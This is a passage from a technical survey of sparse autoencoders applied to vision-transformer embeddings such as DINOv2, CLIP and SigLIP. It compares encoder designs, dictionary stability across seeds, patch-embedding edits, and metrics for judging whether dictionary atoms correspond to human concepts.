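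This argument considers the codes and atoms separately, assuming each time that the other is already correct. In practice, training learns both at once, and the atoms in the sparsest solution need not represent single concepts. For example, if an embedding contains one unit each of fur and grass, with orthogonal directions of length one, two separate atoms incur an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single atom halfway between them reconstructs the same embedding with a code of 1.41, so its penalty is $1.41\lambda$. If furry animals often stand on grass and the dictionary has spare atoms, training favours an extra atom for the combination.

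### What each design assumes about concepts

SAEs differ mostly in their nonlinear step. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe this step as projecting the scores onto a set of permitted codes. The set determines each atom's receptive field, the region of embedding space where the atom is active. An atom can represent exactly one concept only if its receptive field matches the region the concept occupies, so every SAE design implies an assumption about the shape of concepts.

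| Design | Scores that remain in the code | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | All positive scores | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| JumpReLU | All scores above a trained threshold | A flat boundary separates each concept from the others |
| TopK | The $k$ largest scores of each token | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of atoms |
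| BatchTopK | The largest scores in a batch, averaging $k$ per token | A flat boundary separates each concept, and the number of atoms can vary |
| Archetypal | Any of the above | Each atom is close to a weighted average of real embeddings |

The analysis by Hindupur and colleagues covers the first three rows. The BatchTopK row follows from the same reasoning, because keeping the largest scores in a batch amounts to applying one threshold to all its tokens and atoms. Like JumpReLU, BatchTopK can therefore use two atoms for a patch of plain sky and twenty for a crowded patch.

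Hindupur and colleagues tested the assumptions on artificial data. They placed clusters of points in two dimensions at different distances from the origin, with each cluster representing a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had atoms that identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 1. For an inner cluster that no straight line separated from the rest, their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5. TopK SAEs had mediocre scores on both.

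A second test used clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more atoms for clusters with more dimensions and mostly avoided this limit.

Hindupur and colleagues also built SpaDE, an SAE without these two weaknesses. It scores an embedding by its distance to a set of learned points, and its codes add up to 1. Its reconstructions therefore lie in the convex hull of the atoms (the set of their weighted averages), while those of an ordinary SAE can extend indefinitely along the atoms. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes this as the difference between treating concepts as points and treating them as directions. SpaDE scored 1 on both clusters in the first test. On DINOv2 embeddings of ten object classes, its best atoms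 matched the classes more closely than those of the other designs. However, the dictionaries in that experiment had only 200 atoms for 768 dimensions, and the classes were mutually exclusive, so it is weak evidence of how well the designs handle thousands of overlapping concepts.

The archetypal SAE restricts the atoms instead of the codes. An ordinary atom can point in a direction where there are no embeddings at all, and in *Archetypal SAE* Fel and colleagues argue that this freedom makes dictionaries unreliable. They build the dictionary as

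$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $C$ are cluster centres computed from real embeddings. Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of the centres. The correction $\Lambda$ lets each atom move a small distance from its average.

How much this restricts the atoms depends on whether the embeddings have been centred. If they have not, and every image contains at least one unit of grass, then every weighted average does too, so no atom can point along the fur direction alone. If the mean has been subtracted and the centres span all dimensions, their convex hull contains a small ball around the origin. An atom can then point in any direction if it is short enough, and a larger code can make up for its shorter length.

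### The recipe for the DINOv2 dictionary

The dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2-B, used in earlier sections as an example, combines the archetypal decoder with a BatchTopK encoder. Fel and colleagues produced it as follows:

1. They ran the model on 1.4 million ImageNet images, with augmentation (random variations of the images). With 261 tokens per image, one pass gives about 365 million embeddings.
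2. They grouped the embeddings with k-means and kept the 128,000 cluster centres.
3. They defined each of the 32,000 atoms as a weighted average of these centres.
4. They added an encoder with a single layer and a BatchTopK step that left eight atoms active per token.
5. They trained the encoder and the averaging weights for 50 passes through the data, keeping the centres fixed.

The table of averaging weights has 4.1 billion entries, while a free dictionary of the same size would have 25 million. The trained SAE reconstructs the embeddings with an $R^2$ above 88%, so eight active atoms capture most of the variation in a token's 768 entries.

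The unexplained variance, up to 12%, could still contain many concepts. A concept present in one token out of several thousand adds so little to the total variance that the SAE could omit it without visibly lowering $R^2$.

A high $R^2$ also doesn't show that the atoms are the network's own directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained SAEs on DINOv2 and SigLIP with the atoms fixed at random directions, so that only the encoder and biases could learn. These SAEs explained 82% to 89% of the variance, compared with 90% to 96% for ordinary SAEs, but needed two to five times as many active atoms. Reconstruction is therefore informative only in combination with sparsity. The DINOv2 dictionary is much sparser than Li's ordinary SAEs, with eight atoms per token compared with 76 to 552.

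### Common and rare atoms in vision-language models

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, compared five dictionary methods on four models that process both images and text: CLIP, SigLIP, its successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting sequences. They used 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from the COCO dataset. Four of the methods were SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK activation functions. The fifth was Semi-NMF, a factorization in which only the codes have to be non-negative. At equal sparsity, all four SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than Semi-NMF, and BatchTopK was slightly better than the other three.

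They then trained five BatchTopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms on the same SigLIP2 embeddings, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. To compare two dictionaries, they paired the atoms one to one to maximize the average cosine within pairs. This average, the stability score, was only 0.16 for whole dictionaries. But the 512 most-used atoms accounted for about 99% of the total of all codes, and their stability was 0.92.

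If the pairing is much the same in both calculations, the other 3,584 atoms have an average cosine of only about 0.05, so hardly any of them reappear. Some of these unstable atoms still looked meaningful, such as those for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts. Typical stable atoms represented "red" or "two women". Papadimitriou and colleagues explain that rare concepts contribute so little to the reconstruction that training doesn't reliably find them. An SAE is therefore better at finding a model's common concepts than its rare ones, and failing to find a rare concept in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

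They also varied the ratio of images to captions in the training data from 5:1 to 1:5. The ratio changed how many image atoms and caption atoms the SAEs learned, but the most-used atoms stayed similar. This comparison used two-dimensional maps of the dictionaries, which are less precise than the stability score.

Nearly all the most-used atoms were active almost exclusively on images or almost exclusively on captions. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested whether these atoms also point along the direction that separates the two kinds of embedding. They used each atom as a classifier, computing its inner product with every embedding and checking how well the result distinguished images from captions. Many of the most-used atoms separated the two almost perfectly. But a substantial share of the atoms, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, performed close to chance, which means they are nearly orthogonal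 to the subspace that separates images from text.

Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this apparent contradiction to the nonlinear step. Suppose an atom's scores are normally distributed and average half a standard deviation higher for captions than for images. The best threshold then classifies only 60% of embeddings correctly as captions or images. But if the atom is active only when its score is at least 3.5 standard deviations above the image average, it is active on 0.02% of images and 0.13% of captions. With equal numbers of both, about 85% of the embeddings that activate it are captions. The difference between filters and signal directions could also explain the contradiction. The encoder row determines when an atom is active, and it can respond to the difference between images and captions even if the atom is orthogonal to that difference.

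Atoms for images can still be linked to separate atoms for captions. The researchers looked for pairs of atoms that were active on matching images and captions and pointed in similar directions. An image atom for surfboards, for instance, was linked to a group of caption atoms. Such links would let CLIP match a picture to its caption without any atom that is active on both.

### Are archetypal dictionaries more stable?

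SAEs trained on language models show the same instability. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 atoms on one layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the atoms were shared between seeds. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to decompose the embeddings, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

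*Archetypal SAE* (Fel et al.) reports that its design largely solved the problem for vision models. The table shows its results for DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms.

| Method | $R^2$ | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Archetypal SAE with correction | 0.89 | 0.93 |

One interpretation of a stability of about 0.5 is that roughly half the concepts survive retraining and the rest are new. The average alone doesn't show this, because it would also be 0.5 if every atom had turned by 60 degrees.

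Brzozowski and Chung object that the archetypal runs all began with the same dictionary, because k-means produced the same cluster centres each time and each atom started at one of them. The seeds changed only the encoder and the order of the data, while the ordinary SAEs also started from different random atoms. The archetypal dictionaries could therefore agree after training just because they started out the same.

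They tested this on Pythia-160m, a small language model, by measuring the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) from each atom in one run to its nearest atom in the other. With the shared start, the distance stayed at zero throughout training. With random starts, the archetypal constraint slowed the convergence of the two runs. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen to about 0.35 for the archetypal SAE and about 0.17 for an ordinary TopK SAE.

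The cosine can also exaggerate stability. If all embeddings share a large mean, vectors near the data have similar directions whatever they represent. For DINOv2, Brzozowski and Chung found an average cosine of 0.30 between cluster centres, which dropped to zero after they subtracted the mean. *Archetypal SAE* states that the embeddings were standardised, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

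This criticism matters for the 32,000-atom dictionary because Fel and colleagues chose the archetypal design for its stability. A shared start is still useful because other researchers who use the same centres should get a similar dictionary. But that similarity would not show that the atoms reflect DINOv2 rather than the choice of centres. The random-start comparison used a language model, so the archetypal constraint might work better on images.

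### Editing the embeddings of patches

An SAE also provides a way to test whether a model's output depends on an atom. Stevens and colleagues change the embeddings of selected patches in six steps:

1. Encode the embedding $x$ and compute its reconstruction $\hat x$.
2. Record the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat x$.
3. Change one or more entries of the code, for example by setting the entry for "sand" to zero.
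4. Decode the new code to get $\hat x'$.
5. Add the error back: $x' = \hat x' + e$.
6. Feed $x'$ to the component that performs the task, and compare the output with the original output.

Adding the error back ensures that the result differs from $x$ only through the change in the code. The steps reduce to

$$x' = x + \sum_i (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i,$$

so setting one entry to zero subtracts $z_i d_i$. When the atom is active, this is the oblique edit $x - \langle w, x\rangle s$ from earlier, up to a constant, with the encoder row as $w$ and the atom as $s$. If the SAE has learned both correctly for fur, the edit leaves the grass untouched.

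Stevens and colleagues used such edits in two tasks. In bird classification, changing atoms for particular markings changed the predicted species in the expected way. In semantic segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" while preserving the rest of the scene. These results are stronger evidence than a collection of matching images because they show that the component performing the task responds to the atom. They don't show that the atom contains the whole concept, since any information about sand that the SAE failed to reconstruct is part of the error $e$, which is added back in the fifth step.

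Stevens and colleagues also compared what CLIP and DINOv2 had learned. In CLIP they found an atom that was active on Brazilian cityscapes, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest match they found in DINOv2 was active on some of the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps. They conclude that training with captions gives CLIP cultural knowledge that DINOv2 lacks. The difference in training makes this plausible, but the instability of rare atoms weakens the evidence about DINOv2, since another seed might have produced a better atom for Brazil.

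### Does an edit carry over to another seed?

Two atoms from different seeds can point the same way and still be active on different patches. Li therefore compared the effects of removing them. For each atom in one SAE, he found the best match in another and removed the two separately, subtracting $z_i d_i$ from every token at one layer. He then measured how each removal changed all the tokens at the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the change from removing the first atom.

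Li trained five SAEs for each combination of model, layer and dictionary size, and tested 128 atoms from each SAE against their matches in the other four.

| Model and layer | Atoms | Active per token | Pairs that passed | Atoms that passed in all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

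No pair passed when the second SAE had random atoms, or when Li shuffled the matches among trained atoms, so the passes are not an artifact of the test. Even in the best case, an edit found with one SAE failed to carry over to another in 30% of pairs. Only 41% of pairs passed in an earlier run on layer 11 of DINOv2 with 6,144 atoms, so dictionary size seems to matter.

Comparing atoms is not enough, because two SAEs have to agree on the filter as well as the signal direction before their edits have the same effect. In another check, Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every atom but shuffled the encoder rows. Each atom then had a cosine of 1 with its match, yet none of the 640 pairs passed. A rule that required a cosine of at least 0.96 between the atoms and at least 0.71 between the encoder rows predicted the outcome correctly for about 97% of pairs.

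Some pairs may fail because a single atom in one SAE corresponds to several in another. Li tested this by replacing the match with a weighted sum of the contributions of all atoms in the second SAE. At best, this raised the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560, so such splits explain few of the failures. The SAEs were trained on only 4,000 images, compared with 1.4 million for the DINOv2 dictionary, and more data might make them agree more often.

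### How features form during training

In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) followed features through the training of a vision transformer, whereas the work described so far looks for directions in finished models. They saved the network at many points, trained a BatchTopK SAE on the class token at every layer of each saved version, and recorded how strongly each atom was active on each image. They call an atom's activity across the images a feature.

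SAEs trained on embeddings from different layers or training stages have different dictionaries, so finding the same feature again is difficult. Järve and colleagues applied the original SAE to the other layer or stage and checked whether the atom ranked the images in a similar order. This method fails if the network still represents the feature but along a different direction. They also looked for the most similar atom in an SAE trained on the new embeddings, which fails if that SAE happens not to learn the feature. They used the higher of the two correlations.

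They found that the layer where a feature was easiest to detect often changed early in training, more often to an earlier layer than to a deeper one. These changes became rarer later in training, and features in the deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in the shallow layers. The size of the training dataset had little effect on most of these measures.

The method can overstate or understate similarity. Choosing the best match among many atoms raises the similarity even for unrelated features, while SAEs are unstable, so a feature can seem to disappear when only the dictionary has changed. Järve and colleagues reduce the second problem by also using the original SAE. The broad pattern of early movement followed by stability is more reliable than the history of any single feature. This pattern applies only to the class token, so patch features such as fur or grass could form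 at different times and in different layers.

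## Whether dictionary atoms match concepts

An SAE with 32,000 atoms has an overcomplete dictionary because its designer chose that number. If the embeddings varied along only 100 orthogonal concept directions, the SAE would still have 32,000 atoms and could still reconstruct them well. A large dictionary with a high $R^2$ is therefore no evidence that the model uses superposition. It also does not show that the atoms are the model's concepts, since Li's SAEs reconstructed embeddings well even with random atoms.

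Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that even a sparse, nearly orthogonal dictionary need not contain anything a person would recognise. Three kinds of evidence would be more convincing:

- Agreement with labels: the atom is active on images that people have labelled with the concept, and on few others.
- An advantage over chance: the atoms do better than those of an SAE with random parts.
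- Specific effects: changing the concept in an image changes the atom's activity and little else, or changing the atom changes what the model outputs about the concept and little else.

### Trained atoms and random atoms

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three baselines by forcing either an SAE's directions or its pattern of activity to be random. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and in predicting labels from a few atoms (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly exceeded them in editing (0.73 against 0.72). The researchers conclude that these metrics cannot be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. For vision transformers, the study compares feature visualisations from trained and random SAEs on CLIP ViT-B/32 but does not report these scores. The results are a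 reason to require such baselines for vision SAEs, but they do not show how vision SAEs would perform against them.

*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler random baseline and found that trained atoms had a large advantage over it. The team trained SAEs on the class token at all 40 layers of a large DINOv2 model. They used WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a tree, to test whether atoms correspond to categories. For each atom, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. The atom's coverage is the share of that category's classes that activate it.

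An atom that is active on grey whales and killer whales, the only two whales in ImageNet, has a coverage of 1 for "whale". If it is also active on violins, the smallest category that includes all three contains most of the 1,000 classes, and coverage falls below 0.01.

| Directions tested | Number | Coverage above 0.99 | Coverage above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 neurons | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random vectors | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
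| SAE atoms | 491,520 | 479 | 593 |

Only one trained atom in a thousand matched a category, though this was about 80 times the rate for random vectors. The measure is strict because a single stray class can ruin an atom's score, but it also gives an automatic 1 to any atom active on just one class. At layer 36, however, 90 atoms that covered several classes also scored 1, including atoms for whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

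### Matching atoms to labels

WordNet categories leave out colours, patterns and parts. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, instead used the labels of two standard datasets. CUB contains photographs of birds labelled with 312 attributes, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes labelled with 80 kinds of object. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, with 128 to 4,096 atoms, on class tokens from CLIP ViT-L/14 and DINOv2-S. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries of increasing size.

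They first compared each label with single atoms, counting an atom as active whenever its code was above zero and measuring agreement with the F1 score. This is often too strict, because an SAE may split one concept among several atoms. In a related failure called absorption, a general atom develops gaps that specialised atoms fill. A "fur" atom might, for example, stay inactive on foxes because a "fox" atom already accounts for their fur. Klotz and colleagues therefore also searched for small groups of atoms:

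1. Choose the atom that best matches the label, giving precision more weight than recall.
2. Set aside the labelled images on which this atom is active.
3. Choose the atom that best matches the labelled images that remain.
4. Continue up to a limit, normally three atoms, and stop earlier if another atom would not raise the group's F1 score.

The group counts as active when any of its atoms is. Suppose 100 images show fur and one atom is active on 50 of them and on nothing else, which gives it an F1 score of 0.67. Adding a second atom that is active only on 40 of the other 50 raises the group's score to 0.95.

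Larger dictionaries match labels better by chance alone, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. Groups of atoms matched labels better than single atoms did in every design. With up to ten atoms per group, Matryoshka SAEs for CLIP on COCO beat the untrained SAE by 0.34 with a dictionary of 256 atoms and by 0.40 with one of 2,048. But every design scored well below a supervised linear probe for the same labels.

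The search handles only one type of splitting. Klotz and colleagues suggest that "striped belly" could split into an atom for stripes and an atom for bellies. If a group counts as active when either atom is active, it would also respond to striped wings and plain bellies. Recovering the concept would require checking that both atoms are active together, which the method does not do.

Klotz and colleagues also checked whether common metrics can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one or from random activity. The monosemanticity score (MS) estimates whether an atom responds to a single concept by measuring how similar the images that activate it are to one another. It barely changed across the three conditions. A measure of how well the codes preserve each embedding's nearest neighbours was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained one. The label-matching score fell clearly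 in both control conditions. However, this is an easier test than that of Korznikov and colleagues, because nothing in an untrained SAE has adapted to the data. Klotz and colleagues did not test SAEs with random atoms and a trained encoder.

### Changing one attribute in an image

An atom that matches a concept's labels may, like a probe, be responding to something that often appears with the concept. To detect this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to produce pairs of pictures that differ in one labelled attribute. The bird set has 2,933 pairs, such as the same bird with a solid and a spotted breast. The COCO set has 2,534 pairs in which one kind of object has been removed from the scene.

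In the bird example, the atoms for "spotted" should become active and those for "solid" should become inactive. The score is the average change in the added attribute's group of atoms minus the average change in the removed attribute's group. A perfect dictionary would score 2 on the birds and 1 on COCO, where the researchers only removed objects. Untrained SAEs and random activity scored close to zero.

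For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's bird embeddings, the match with labels kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 atoms, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, groups of atoms that matched the labels better were hardly any more responsive to edits. This can happen when an atom matches a label but represents a related concept. For example, the four images that most activated one "sports ball" atom all showed tennis scenes, including one without a visible ball, so the atom probably represents tennis.

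The edits also affected atoms for other concepts. Of the groups matched to attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone, 21% on birds and 12% on COCO still switched on or off. Klotz and colleagues consider this drift low, but an ideal dictionary would have almost none. For a dataset with many attributes, even 12% means that one edit switches several unrelated groups. Some of the drift may come from the edits themselves, since about 10% of the bird pairs that passed an automatic filter failed a blind recheck. Attributes such as "yellow head" and "yellow throat" can also share an atom.

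Unlike the embedding edits by Stevens and colleagues, this experiment does not show that the rest of the network uses the atoms.

### Predicting an atom's activity from captions

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a test from language models that does not need a fixed list of concepts. If an atom represents something describable, a good description should make it possible to predict where the atom is active. Their method has five steps:

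1. Train an SAE on patch embeddings.
2. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid and let LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, describe each square.
3. Give the language model Gemma the descriptions from five images that strongly activate an atom, along with the atom's activation in each square. Gemma writes one sentence that explains what the atom detects.
4. Give Gemma this sentence and descriptions from ten other images, five that strongly activate the atom and five random ones. Gemma predicts the activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10.
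5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the autointerpretability score (AIS).

Shuffling the captions lowered the average score in one configuration from 0.35 to −0.01, so the predictions depend on what the captions contain.

They also compared Gemma with people. Sixteen participants gave usable answers for two atoms, one active on branches and one on water. The participants saw the images instead of the captions. On a scale from 0 to 2, Gemma scored 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, and the participants averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Across 14 images, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). This is weak support for using the method in place of human judgment, because both atoms were easy to describe and the interval is very wide.

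The main experiment combined three SAE designs with three models (DINOv2, a supervised ViT and SigLIP) and three datasets (CUB, Caltech 101 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet). Every dictionary had 12,288 atoms, and the researchers scored up to 200 of the most active ones. The matching-pursuit SAE in the last row builds its code in 100 steps, each time adding the atom whose inner product with the residual is largest.

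| Design | Atoms active per patch | $R^2$ | Coherence | Mean AIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | about 6,150 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.75 to 1.00 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.89 to 0.99 | 0.84 to 0.99 | 0.28 to 0.43 |

All the SAEs reconstructed the embeddings well, but Gemma could predict their atoms' activity only moderately well at best. On the bird images, in DINOv2's final layer, SAE atoms scored somewhat higher (0.35) than the model's own neurons (0.28).

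These numbers are weak evidence about the strong form of the hypothesis, because most of the SAEs were not sparse. The embeddings have 384 or 768 dimensions, and the ReLU and TopK SAEs used several times that many atoms per patch. The atoms of the ReLU SAEs may also have hardly moved during training. Their coherence is 0.2111 in all six SAEs for ViT and SigLIP and 0.3146 in all three for DINOv2, whatever the dataset. Coherence should not match to four decimals across separate training runs on different embeddings. Both values are close to what random directions would give, which is about 0.20 in 768 dimensions and 0.28 in 384. If the atoms did stay near their random starting directions, an AIS of up to 0.35 is possible without learned directions, which is the problem Korznikov and colleagues warn about.

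A high AIS doesn't guarantee that an atom represents a single concept either. Gemma's explanation for one ReLU atom was that it detects green vegetation, and predictions based on this explanation had a correlation of 0.76 with the atom's activity. But in the images used for the explanation, a patch of blue sky activated the atom as strongly as a leaf. Low scores are also ambiguous because the captions lose information. An atom could respond consistently to a fine texture and still score badly if LLaVA's captions omit the texture.

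### Why the metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared AIS with the usual metrics across the 27 combinations. Besides $R^2$, coherence and MS, these included the average distance from each atom to the nearest real embedding. Their published results give the following correlations:

| Pair of metrics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| AIS and $R^2$ | 0.22 |
| AIS and MS | −0.33 |
| AIS and coherence | −0.16 |
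| AIS and distance from real embeddings | 0.04 |
| Share of active atoms and coherence | −0.91 |
| Share of active atoms and distance from real embeddings | 0.79 |
| Coherence and distance from real embeddings | −0.87 |

None of the usual metrics predicts AIS. The only strong correlations are among the share of active atoms, coherence and distance from real embeddings, and two of these three correlations are contrary to expectation. The strong form combines sparse codes with low coherence, but here the sparser SAEs had higher coherence. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric computed without reference labels can verify that an SAE is interpretable.

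The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations support it less strongly than they appear to. The share of active atoms takes only three values, one per design, so the strong correlations mostly reflect the difference between the ReLU SAEs and the other two designs. If the ReLU SAEs' atoms barely moved during training, their low coherence is not evidence of what training produces. The weak correlations are also imprecise. Even if the 27 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.33 would run from about −0.63 to 0.06.

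The negative correlation between AIS and MS may come partly from how the researchers computed MS:

$$\text{MS} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq l} a_i\, a_l\, S_{il}$$

Here $a_i$ is the atom's activation on image $i$, scaled between 0 and 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity between images $i$ and $l$. The formula divides by the number of image pairs, whereas a weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights $a_i a_l$. Suppose an atom is fully active on 1% of the images, which are all identical, and inactive on the rest. The weighted average would be 1, but the formula gives about 0.0001. It therefore penalises rare concepts, and the sparse matching-pursuit SAEs got the lowest MS despite having the highest AIS on average.

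### Coherent activity and deleted atoms

MS also depends on the network that supplies the image similarities. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) found that the average cosine between two images was 0.52 in CLIP, 0.33 in the vision-language model BLIP2 and 0.07 in DINOv3. The same SAE therefore looks more monosemantic when CLIP supplies the similarities.

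Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score (TMS), uses only the SAE's codes. They count an atom as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. For two images that activate the atom, they divide the number of atoms active on both by the number active on at least one. If the atoms for fur, ears and grass are active on one image and those for fur, ears and snow on the other, the images share two of four atoms, which gives 0.5. An atom's TMS is the average over many such pairs.

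Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 SAEs on each of the three models, using the 100-class Mini-ImageNet dataset. (Their version of DINOv3 is convolutional.) Within each SAE, atoms with a higher TMS tended to have a higher MS, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.93. This is compatible with the negative correlation that Chiaburu and colleagues found between MS and AIS, because TMS and MS both measure how similar an atom's images are, whereas AIS measures how well a sentence predicts the atom's activity.

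To test whether coherent atoms are useful for interventions, they trained a linear probe to predict the image class from the SAE's codes. For each class, they set the codes with the largest weights to zero and measured how far the probe's accuracy on that class fell. The table shows the correlation between this drop and an SAE's average TMS or MS across the 18 SAEs.

| Model | One atom deleted: TMS | One atom deleted: MS | Four atoms deleted: TMS | Four atoms deleted: MS |
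|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Deleting atoms reduced accuracy more in SAEs with more coherent atoms, though for CLIP this relationship disappeared when 16 or 32 atoms were deleted. The number of active atoms could explain part of the result. SAEs with only ten active atoms per image often had higher TMS, and each of their active atoms carries more information, so deleting one does more damage. The test shows only that the probe relied on the deleted atoms, not that the original model uses them, because the edit doesn't affect that model. The reported drop also doesn't show whether accuracy fell for other classes.

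Coherence is an imperfect measure of whether an atom represents one concept. An atom for "red" should be active on apples, buses and sunsets, which share few other atoms, so it would score low even if it represented red perfectly. An atom that mixes fur and grass would score high in a collection of images where the two usually occur together.

### SAE atoms and supervised probes

For a concept that already has labels, the probe is usually the better detector. The comparison by Klotz and colleagues shows this most directly because it scores probes and groups of atoms on the same labels. This is expected, since the probe is trained to detect the concept, while the SAE's atoms have to cover everything that varies in the embeddings. An attribute as rare as purple underparts contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction error, and the atoms matched to it retrieved no birds that had it.

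A fairer question for the SAE is how much class information its whole code preserves. Filus and Pokuciński compared linear probes on the codes with linear probes on the original embeddings:

| Model | Accuracy on embeddings | Accuracy on SAE codes |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 93.1% | 89.8% to 92.4% |
| CLIP | 89.8% | 56.5% to 88.2% |
| BLIP2 | 96.5% | 89.4% to 95.5% |

The codes lost some information in every case, and the CLIP codes with ten active atoms lost the most. Olson and colleagues found that SAE codes raised accuracy on ImageNet from 83.2% to 83.8% for DINOv2 and from 79.7% to 81.9% for CLIP. But on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same classes, accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.3% for DINOv2. The gains need not mean that the atoms match concepts. A linear probe on the codes is a nonlinear function of the embedding, so it can draw boundaries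 that a linear probe on the embedding itself cannot. Olson and colleagues also note that more tuning might have helped the probes on the original embeddings.

SAEs have a different advantage, which is that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label. This makes it sensible to use them for discovery and then switch to supervised methods:

1. Look at the images that activate an atom and form a hypothesis about the concept.
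2. Collect labelled images that include the concept without its usual companions, and the companions without the concept.
3. Train a probe on these images to detect the concept.
4. Estimate the signal direction from the same images if the aim is to edit embeddings.

The second step would reveal that a "sports ball" atom represents tennis. The fourth step matters because the probe's vector is a filter rather than a signal direction. An edit based on labelled images also depends less on the SAE's random seed.

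Acting on atoms directly can still make sense, because labels may be expensive and probes trained on few images are unreliable. An SAE also estimates its atoms together, so it can in principle separate correlated concepts that a difference of means would mix. For a concept without good labels, an atom that passes an editing test may be the best direction available.

### Missing labels and dictionary size

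Poor agreement with labels does not always mean that the SAE failed. Klotz and colleagues found that atoms matched to "orange upperparts" also responded to birds with orange underparts, so the atoms had captured the colour but not its place on the body. One of the images that most activated the "striped breast" atoms showed the pattern but lacked the label. Unmatched atoms may represent backgrounds or simple visual properties that the datasets do not label. But missing labels cannot explain why the "sports ball" atom responded to an image with no visible ball.

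Defenders can also object to the dictionary sizes. On CLIP's bird embeddings, label matching was best with 512 atoms for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka, both fewer than the number of dimensions. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes, but their setup may favour such sizes. They trained the bird SAEs only on CUB, where the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed test images worse, a sign of overfitting. A dictionary with thousands of atoms may also split "dog" into too many breeds for a group of three atoms to cover. Label matching declined less in larger dictionaries for DINOv2 than for CLIP, so the best size depends on the model as well as the labels. These results don't show how well the 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2-B would match labelled concepts.

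Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a more general defence in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They define a concept as a set of examples. Under this definition, the inputs that activate an atom form a concept even if people have no word for it, so an atom is polysemantic only relative to human vocabulary.

They also show that several ReLU atoms together can isolate a concept that lies between others, which a single atom cannot. Suppose small, medium and large objects lie at 1, 2 and 3 along a line. If one atom is active above 1.5 and another below 2.5, only medium objects activate both. The groups that Klotz and colleagues used would not isolate medium objects, because a group activates when any one of its atoms does.

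This defence explains some mismatches, but it is not evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. If every set of activating images counts as a concept, then even atoms with random directions match concepts. Someone who claims that an unnamed atom is meaningful still has to show that it does something a random atom does not, such as changing the model's output in a consistent and specific way.

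## Where single, nearly orthogonal directions fall short

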